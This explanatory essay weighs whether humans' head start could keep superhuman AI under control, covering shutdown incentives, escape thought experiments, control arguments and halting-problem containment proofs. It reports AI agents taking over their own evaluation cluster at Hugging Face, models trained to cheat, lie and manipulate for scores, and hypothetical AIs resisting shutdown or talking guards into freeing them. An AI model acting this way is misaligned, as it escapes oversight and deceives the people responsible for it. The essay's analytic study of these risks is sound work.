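# Could humans with a head start control AI smarter than themselves?

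## What the question means and what a head start consists of

A superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. No existing system is widely agreed to meet that description. If one ever does, humans will have a head start. They will have designed and trained it after trying out weaker systems, and they will own nearly all the world's money, machinery, weapons and institutions on the day it begins to run. Whether that head start would let people stay in control is an open question. Mathematicians and engineers were already arguing about it in 1960, decades before anyone could hope to build such a system.

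### Superhuman AI, control and alignment

Published definitions of superintelligence all cover a broad range of abilities but are vague about how far it must exceed human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that Burden et al. (2023) quote in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to such systems, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Both definitions compare the machine with individual people. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave a much larger example in September 2026, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, when he described a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together.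 The difference matters because humans also have numbers and organisation, so a machine that beats every individual scientist might still be less capable than scientists collectively. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that writers on superintelligence seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which one can rank every agent. If it is several quantities, a system could be far ahead in research and behind in something else that decides the outcome.

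Control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct or shut down a system, regardless of the system's preferences. Being able to stop a system this year but not next year doesn't count, nor does obedience that depends on the system's goodwill. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook is not fully in control of getting fed. By this definition, people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence through disruption alone, and they can also keep what they care about without directly commanding any AI. The narrower definition fits a contest between people and a particular system, but control comes in degrees under both, as the paper observes.

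Alignment means making a system's own aims match what its makers intend, so that they don't have to compete with it for control. Either alignment or control can exist without the other. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program has the wrong aim, but an owner who counted his stock every week and could halt the line would lose only a week's bottles. He would have control without alignment. Conversely, an AI might run a country's power grid exactly as its makers wish when nobody can any longer switch it off. Its makers have lost control of an aligned system, and they will notice only if its aims drift or they change their minds about what they want.

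An off switch does not by itself guarantee that humans can control an AI. Burden et al. summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about an AI that has a shutdown button and acts to maximise a numerical score, its utility. If shutdown scores too low compared with carrying on, the AI has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If shutdown scores too high, it has a reason to behave so badly that someone must press it. If the scores are set so that the AI is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. None of these settings produces a "corrigible" system, meaning one that its overseers can easily correct. The result covers agents that maximise a score, and Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously work that way. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

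A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower humanity if it tried. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also applies the phrase to geopolitics, where states fear that a rival will get such an advantage from AI. A decisive strategic advantage is different from superhuman ability. A superhuman AI on an isolated computer may not have the advantage, at least until it persuades someone to connect it, while many less capable systems that together run the armies, factories and power stations might. Once any AI has this advantage, people could no longer overrule it if it resisted, so control in the sense above has ended and their safety depends on alignment alone.

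### The five parts of a head start

A head start is any advantage that humans hold before a superhuman AI exists. It has five parts, and each has its own mechanism.

- Humans make the first move: they choose the system's design, training and permissions before it can act, which lets them shape its aims and build in limits.
- Humans have the resources and the numbers, so an AI that wanted power would have to obtain it from people who can refuse, or take it from people who can fight back.
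- Humans have time to prepare, which they can spend on safety research, on securing computers and laboratories, and on law.
- Humans can practise on weaker systems, whose failures are survivable, and correct their methods before the stakes rise.
- Humans can use weaker AI to help oversee stronger AI, checking work that is too fast or too difficult for people to check unaided.

The parts of a head start depend on one another. Müller notes that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends significantly on the speed of "take-off", the transition from ordinary AI to superintelligence. A slow take-off gives people more time and a longer series of intermediate systems to practise on and use as overseers. A sudden one leaves less time to prepare and makes the first system that could hurt people rather unlike the last one they tested. Even Aguirre, who thinks superhuman AI can't be controlled,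 expects well-made AI tools to help people govern powerful AI.

### The early dispute, 1951 to 1965

Alan Turing raised the possibility of humans losing such a contest in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He suggested that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing considered keeping the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. The remark leaves open whether the off switch would keep working.

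Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a reason why it might not in a May 1960 article in *Science*. He disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain open to human interference. His example was checkers programs developed at IBM, which reviewed the games they had played, adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that when a machine learns this way, its designer no longer understands how it reaches its conclusions or what its moves are for.

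The central step in Wiener's argument concerns speed. People control things through feedback, by observing, judging and then acting. A patient with ataxia can have sound muscles and still fall over because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but lack the information to use it in time. Wiener wrote that when a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, a requirement now called alignment.

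The argument from feedback is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require the machine to be cleverer than its operators. The checkers example is weaker than Wiener thought. He took the program's victories to show that it had escaped the fully effective control of its maker, but a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the machine off. That objection doesn't defeat the argument from feedback. Slowing the machine down, or fitting it with automatic checks that run at its own speed, would partly answer the argument, and the second option leads to using machines as overseers.

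Wiener also saw a difficulty with practice. A learning machine could not be trained for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive. Wiener was writing about training the machine, but people who practice on weaker AI systems have a similar problem, because they too must hope that practice resembles the real situation.

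Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In extracts preserved in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. On this view the size of the human lead doesn't matter, because the machine is not an independent agent. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work for a fellow academic, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears "largely unjustified", but granted that computers were moving into many domains that Wiener had once thought closed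 to them.

Samuel's account described the computers of 1960 and the next two decades well, but it has two weak points. First, it allows for subsidiary intentions. Every intention in the bottle factory comes from the owner's instruction or follows from it, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Second, it assumes that a programmer writes the rules. As Aguirre describes the process, developers of modern AI choose a score and let an automatic procedure adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the system does well on it. They cannot tell from those numbers what the system will do. Humans still supply everything that goes in, so they do make the first move, but they now make it by choosing a training process rather than by specifying what the system does.

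In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) expected machines to design better machines in an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in human extermination. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, which is essentially what is now called alignment. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) put the emphasis on control. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

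Good's proviso assumes that people will not know how to control the machine when they switch it on. They will have to learn how from the machine itself, and they can rely on what it tells them only if it is already docile, though making it docile is a large part of why they needed the method. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. If so, humans get only one chance to act first. Good still did not want to wait, and he opened his abstract by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

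### Three claims of different strength

Someone who doubts that a head start will save humanity may mean that a lead does not guarantee control, that humans would probably lose control despite a lead, or that no lead could ever be enough. Writers often switch between these claims, though they require quite different evidence.

One credible way for a lead to fail is enough to show that it does not guarantee control. Either a proof that some systems defeat every possible check or a well-documented case of a weaker party losing despite a comparable head start would suffice. Wiener's argument from speed also supports this claim, since it describes how control can fail, but it does not estimate how often. The claim is easy to accept but decides little by itself, because a head start can be useful without guaranteeing control, just as brakes are worth fitting even though they do not guarantee that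 a car will stop in time.

Supporting the claim that humans would probably lose control requires knowing how often the side with the head start keeps control, how that changes as the gap in ability widens, and how reliably a weaker overseer catches a stronger system's errors. The claim must also specify the size of the head start and of the ability gap, or no finding could count for or against it. Tegmark told CBS News that he puts the probability of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%", but he was speaking of a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect a slower, better-prepared humanity to keep control.

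Measurements cannot show that every head start is too small, because there is always a larger one that nobody has tested. Showing that requires an argument from principle, such as Aguirre's claim that superhuman AI would be "inherently uncontrollable" because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. That premise is open to dispute. A player who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, and can switch off the computer afterwards. A case of a much weaker party reliably controlling a much stronger one against its wishes would be evidence against Aguirre's conclusion. He accepts that people might one day choose to build superhuman AI, once they have the science and institutions to do it safely. However, he pictures these systems as something like wise benefactors, so he is hoping they would be aligned with people who no longer controlled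 them.

A proof that no head start is enough would also establish the weaker claims. The reverse does not hold, because even if a hundred head starts failed, a larger one might have worked. None of these claims implies catastrophe without a further premise about what the system would do once people could not stop it.

There is only indirect evidence about any of them, because nobody has yet had a superhuman AI to control. CBS News reported in September 2026 that superintelligence had not been achieved, and the experts it interviewed disagreed widely about how far off it was. Tegmark thought people were "so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near matching general human capabilities. Games allow skill and handicap to be measured exactly, under rules that neither player can change. Mathematical models give firm conclusions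 about whatever satisfies their assumptions. History provides examples of real conquests and institutions, but with humans on both sides. Present AI is the most similar to superhuman AI, and CBS News recounts an incident in which an AI model under test at OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. Evidently an AI does not have to be superhuman to escape its operators' control for a while, but we can only extrapolate how much harder a superhuman one would be to control.

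## The argument that greater intelligence defeats a lead

Many people who doubt that a head start would be enough do not reason from the behaviour of present AI. They reason from what any much more intelligent opponent could do. Writers word the argument differently, but most versions need four premises:

1. To control an agent that does not want to be controlled, people must either anticipate its options or block them.
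2. An agent more intelligent than its controllers will find options that they cannot list.
3. The controllers fix their preparations in advance, while the agent can study those preparations and adapt to them.
4. A single lasting failure may be irreversible.

If all four premises are true, people may still leave a gap that only a more intelligent agent would notice, however long they prepare, and the agent has to find only one. The premises include no estimate of how likely the agent is to find one. They therefore give much stronger support to the claim that a lead does not guarantee control than to the claim that humans would probably lose control.

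### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The idea that people cannot list a superior mind's options goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In 1993 he predicted superhuman machines within thirty years. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that he thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later stated the idea more precisely on Arbital, an online encyclopedia.

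Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves, at least without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* says that as people grow more confident in the program's strength, they become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

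People therefore can't prepare for a superhuman AI by listing its moves and planning a response to each. They can still know something about it, though, and Arbital rejects the view that humans are "epistemically helpless" about minds greater than their own. Neither Deep Blue's engineers nor its opponent could predict its moves, but only the opponent had reason to worry, because the engineers wanted it to win. Unpredictability threatens the people in charge only when the system's aims conflict with theirs.

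Yudkowsky uses a related term, "cognitive uncontainability", for an agent whose possible strategies a person cannot hold in mind all at once. In the strong form, the agent also uses facts the person doesn't know, so the person could read a plan and still not see why it works. For example, a medieval engineer with the plans for an air conditioner would not expect cold air to come out, because nobody then knew how compressing and expanding a gas changes its temperature.

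Whether an agent can be contained depends on the setting as well as the agent. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess has far too many positions for that, and a computer with an internet connection allows even more possibilities. People could use part of a head start to limit the options an AI's surroundings give it, though this would also make the AI less useful.

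### Gorillas, a children's prison and an alien message

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019), an article drawn from the book, uses chimpanzees to answer the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. An opponent can be decisively ahead without being better at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, but this has not protected them.

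The comparison with gorillas shows that existing first and being physically stronger do not protect a species from a more intelligent one. It is better evidence of what happens to the losing side than of whether a side with a head start would lose, because gorillas did not design humans, practise on weaker versions of them or know that there was anything to prepare for.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, asks people to imagine being held in a prison built by five-year-olds. Although the children have a head start, an adult would soon find a loose bar or talk one of them into opening the door. But the prison is weak because five-year-olds are bad builders, and ordinary prisons hold plenty of inmates who are cleverer than their guards. The comparison works only if human engineering would look as childish to a superhuman AI as a five-year-old's does to an adult,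 and that is close to what the comparison is meant to show.

The possibility that an AI could persuade its guard to release it is harder to dismiss. The Museum of Synthetic Voices retells a 1993 thought experiment in which Vinge imagined being confined to a house, with only limited communication with his masters. They think a million times more slowly than he does, so a year for him is about half a minute for them. Vinge had little doubt that he would eventually think of helpful advice that would also set him free. The masters could ignore everything he said, but then they would have no reason to keep him, just as nobody would have a reason to build a superhuman AI and never use its answers.

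Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message" also takes the prisoner's side. Its characters live inside a simulation and are cleverer and think far faster than the beings who run it. They work out the physics of the outside world from a few images, and eventually trick someone outside into mixing the ingredients they need to act there. The outsiders never suspect anything, even though they have nearly every advantage that humans expect to have over an AI.

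The story illustrates how much a fast thinker might learn from little data, but its author decided how much the images would reveal. In reality, some facts can be learned only through experiments, which can't be rushed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues on these grounds that a new superintelligence would start with the knowledge of its time and learn more about the physical world only as fast as it could run experiments. This limit is real but perhaps loose, because an AI trained on much of what people have written would start with far more information than a few images.

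### Which premises carry the weight

The premise that control means anticipating or blocking an agent's options is nearly true by definition, but it leaves people two ways they might control a smarter AI. First, they can block an option without having anticipated it. Second, they can deter the AI. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that a rational AI will try to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of success, so people don't have to close every route as long as the remaining ones look bad enough to the AI. The premise also concerns an agent that does not want to be controlled, and none of the other three premises explains why an AI would resist control.

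The premise about unlisted options is sound in any rich environment, and current systems already provide evidence for it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers that ran their own evaluation. However, an option that nobody listed may not work, and some settings contain none that do.

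The premise about fixed preparations is too strong as stated. People can watch a system, repair what it breaks and change the rules, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what human intervention requires: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. A much faster AI leaves people too little time to respond, and a more intelligent one can hide the information they need. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but this difference between components doesn't show how much faster an AI would plan. MIRI's example of Go is more relevant. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best, which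 left people very little time to study a system at their own level.

The argument depends most on irreversibility. Without it, the other premises imply only that humans will sometimes fail, repair the damage and know more next time, as they do with computer security. If a failure can't be undone, humans have to succeed every time. Suppose an AI makes 100 independent attempts to escape for good, and its controllers have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The probability that they stop them all is only about 37%. Real attempts would not be independent, and controllers who caught one would learn from it, but they still could not accept the small failure rate that is tolerable elsewhere.

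It is uncertain whether failure would be permanent. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways badly motivated AI might take the future from humans, through rapid destruction or by gradually accumulating power and resources. The gradual route gives people many more chances to notice and reverse it. The argument also tends to merge two steps, AI systems acquiring a great deal of power and humans losing theirs. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats the second as a further question.

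### Three recent statements of the argument

The four premises don't explain why an AI would resist its makers. MIRI's explanation is that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It concludes that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Because this conclusion is limited to methods and understanding like today's, a head start could still matter. MIRI also claims that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe.

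Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI by an automatic process instead of designing it, and that the goals it ends up with may differ from what they rewarded. Similarly, people evolved a taste for energy-rich food but went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would have to get this right on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI could take over and safety depends on its choosing not to.

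*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) attempts something more ambitious, which is to show that control fails even if the AI's aims are good. It defines meaningful human control by five requirements:

- people can comprehend the system;
- they can modify its goals;
- they can set boundaries on its behaviour;
- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre then gives three arguments that humans could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. Control is adversarial, and humans would face a faster and more capable adversary. Even with perfect alignment, the difference in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition between developers erodes the controls they put in place.

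An analogy supports the argument about speed. In it, a human chief executive runs a company that works fifty times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff mean well but find bureaucratic ways round an executive who is hardly ever available, until the company in effect runs itself. Clark found this "quite persuasive".

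The argument is persuasive about detailed supervision, but slow owners already control fast organisations by other means. Shareholders may meet once a year, and they rely on budgets, auditors and the power to dismiss a board. Those arrangements work because the auditors keep pace with the company and the courts will enforce the owners' decisions. The analogy therefore shows that a slow overseer needs fast, trustworthy agents, but it doesn't rule out that such agents could exist.

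The five requirements are also strict, since failing any one counts as losing meaningful control. People who fail to comprehend a system might still be able to shut it down. And a loss of control in Aguirre's sense need not be a disaster. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he distinguished being safe from being in control, using the example of parents, who are aligned with their children and try hard to keep them safe.

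*Control Inversion* describes fundamental obstacles to control but concedes that a technical route to a controlled superintelligence might exist in theory. Developers would build formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, and expand the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. Aguirre thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. If so, part of the paper's case is about how people are using their lead rather than whether any lead could be enough.

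### Shaping the opponent's aims

AI developers choose how to train a system, so perhaps they can produce one that never resists, whereas gorillas did not choose what humans would want and a jailer does not choose his prisoner's character. Russell's article quotes a short version of this reply from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning: AIs will not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them".

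Russell argues that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody builds one in, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Developers would therefore have to train it to be willing to accept correction, in addition to giving it an objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five conditions that Soares and others set for this in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, make sure any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Attempts to satisfy all five by adjusting an agent's scores run into the trade-offs that Soares and his colleagues found.

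A benevolent goal doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent whose goal of human welfare was correctly specified would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could still have a reason to make people less likely to overrule it, since that need not harm anyone. For example, it might make itself indispensable or become very good at talking people out of objections. In the extreme case, people would keep a formal veto that they could never use.

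The argument in *The Veto Variable* applies only to agents that see no corrective value in being overruled. An agent that is unsure what people want can treat an override as information, and Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* to build machines with this uncertainty. The proposal is promising while the uncertainty lasts. A machine that became confident, rightly or wrongly, that it knew what people wanted would learn less from their objections and have less reason to accept them.

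*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligence that accepts correction is odd, because it accepts constraints it could overcome. The paper argues that explaining this by the AI's genuine commitment to accepting them only restates the alignment problem. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that developers will solve that problem. But it does not refute the reply, because if they did solve it, there would be no contest between humans and the AI, and the four premises would not apply.

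Humans get to shape an AI's aims first, but developers cannot yet do this reliably. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, argued in lectures in 2026 that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano and Wiblin add that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

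Shaping might also fail without leading to a fight. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AI with the wrong aims would probably cooperate with humans or avoid conflict with them. But the patterns it relies on come from systems of mutually powerful agents, so they would protect humans only while humans had enough power to be worth cooperating with.

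### Barriers and bounded effects

People might restrict what an AI can reach instead of guessing what it will try, just as a bank vault can stop burglars whose plans its maker never anticipated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as alternatives to approving every action by hand.

The 2026 paper on knowledge boundaries goes further and claims that such barriers slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. Suppose, for example, that an ordinary agent needs 100 days to reach a goal and a brilliant one needs one day. If both must also wait 30 days for an authorisation, they take 130 days and 31 days, and the brilliant agent's advantage falls from a hundredfold to about fourfold. In the paper's simulation, adding such chokepoints substantially reduced the benefit of extra intelligence.

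The result holds only if the agent has to go through the chokepoint. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that an AI that manipulated people into helping it would still need institutional and technical approval to gain decisive control. But people staff the institutions and software runs the technical checks, and the dispute is over whether a superhuman AI could get around both. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about a barrier beforehand.

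The AI also does not have to break a barrier if people remove it themselves. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted machine. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes the same pressure in business. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to AI, and across a whole economy humans could give up their leading role without any contest. This seems a more serious weakness in the reply than any cunning escape, because it requires no superhuman ability.

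Another reply is that the effects of an AI's moves may have limits even if the moves themselves are unpredictable. People can't predict where a chess program will move, but they know its piece will land on one of 64 squares. Intelligence is also not the same as power, and a superhuman AI would still be limited by the laws of physics and the time experiments take.

Limits of this kind are real, but they help only if they are tight enough. An AI that could do nothing worse than start a large war would have limited effects but would still be dangerous. Tight limits are also easiest to set on the least useful systems. People can be fairly confident about the worst an AI can do if it may only answer yes or no to questions in pure mathematics, but if it designs drugs, they may not understand its output well enough to know, as in the air conditioner problem.

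### Where the two sides part

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares people who expect the first builder of a superintelligence to dominate the world with people who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both groups believe that superintelligence is coming soon and will be immensely powerful, but they disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control.

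Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the premises that divide optimists from pessimists about existential risk. They used several language models to break down guests' reasoning in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many prominent AI researchers, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair, looking for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were sorted.

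The paper's worked example is a disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the control of superintelligence effectively unsolvable in the long run. Their disagreement stems partly from the premise about adaptation, that capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. It also stems from two questions about irreversibility. One is whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and the other is whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance. They do not disagree about whether a more intelligent agent would have options that people cannot list. LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks, and part of Yampolskiy's conclusion is that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both of those claims could be true.

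Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute among all the guests as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, and some argue that a designed system lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists see AI as a process that produces abilities and failures beyond what its makers can foresee. The two sides disagree about whether developers can shape a system's aims, and tests on present systems can at least narrow that disagreement.

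## Mathematical proofs that control cannot be guaranteed

Several researchers say they have proved mathematically that a head start cannot guarantee control. The best-known proof relies on a result about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to find out whether one does since 1742. Running the program may not settle the question, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop a minute later or never.

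The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always determines in finite time whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called the Predictor. Someone could then write a contrary program that runs the Predictor on the contrary program's own code and does the opposite of what the Predictor says. If the Predictor answers "finishes", the program loops forever, and if it answers "runs forever", the program stops, so the Predictor is wrong either way. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure answers every case correctly.

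### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, which they name Harm, that takes any program and its input and decides whether running it will harm people. Their proof that Harm cannot exist has five steps:

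1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any computation T that may or may not finish. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program with two instructions, which are to run T and then to do something that harms people.
4. The new program reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes, so it is dangerous if T finishes and harmless if T runs for ever.
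5. Give the new program to Harm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it does not.

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For instance, if T is the search through the even numbers, anyone who could tell whether the new program is dangerous could also settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open for nearly three centuries.

To extend the theorem from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that at least one of its available operations harms people. The machine's input could then be a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people when the computation finishes, so no procedure could decide in every case whether the machine will cause harm.

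*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of the same paper, claimed that containment was impossible in principle. The published version claims this only for "total containment" and concedes that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem.

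### What the theorem leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made the main objection within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers want to know about a particular program, not every possible one. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

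The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program is meant to close this gap. CSER replies that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and this seems right. An AI could also run unfamiliar code for at most an hour with no outside connections, and then it would not matter whether the code would ever finish. A superhuman AI might remove the time limit, but that depends on its aims and the security of its computer, which the theorem does not cover.

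The proof doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence and applies equally to a calendar app that can run other programs. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. The checker's intelligence doesn't matter either, as long as it follows a procedure, so a superintelligence inspecting software written by humans would face the same limit. The theorem therefore can't show that a wider gap in ability makes control harder, which is what someone who doubts the value of a head start needs to know. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca, speaking of human-level AI, asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Ordinary prisons work even though nobody has that degree of control.

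Turing's proof concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If a program running on its own is still going after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and will never finish. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any real computer, but this is little help in practice. Even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how quickly small programs become unmanageable with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and for the one with six, the number of steps has more than 36,000 digits.

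Limiting the time an AI has to act can help more than limiting its memory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the halting problem to prove that no procedure can decide for every hacked agent whether it will ever stop accepting correction. However, a checker can decide whether an agent will stop accepting correction within a fixed number of steps.

A checker can also block every harmful program by rejecting any program it cannot prove safe. The theorem does not rule this out, because its definition of containment requires the checker to let every harmless program run. However, such a checker also rejects some safe systems. Alfonseca and colleagues think this makes the approach useless for superintelligence. They argue that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, while an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate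 change must take in the state of the world. CSER is more hopeful, noting that researchers have verified an operating system. The theorem does not show how many useful systems a cautious checker would reject, which is an engineering question.

A low error rate is only partly reassuring, because a checker that is right about 99.9999% of programs could still fail badly against someone who chooses a program to fool it. A superhuman AI might do this when designing its own successor. Its greater intelligence would then be an advantage, but not because of undecidability.

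### Yampolskiy's standard of certainty

Roman Yampolskiy, who disagreed with LeCun in the podcast study, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that none of four kinds of control offers both safety and control with 100% certainty. He illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes him to the gym for his own good, without waiting for an order.

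His proof about explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI cannot follow, whatever it does. A human soldier couldn't follow it either, and the person who gave the order could still switch the AI off.

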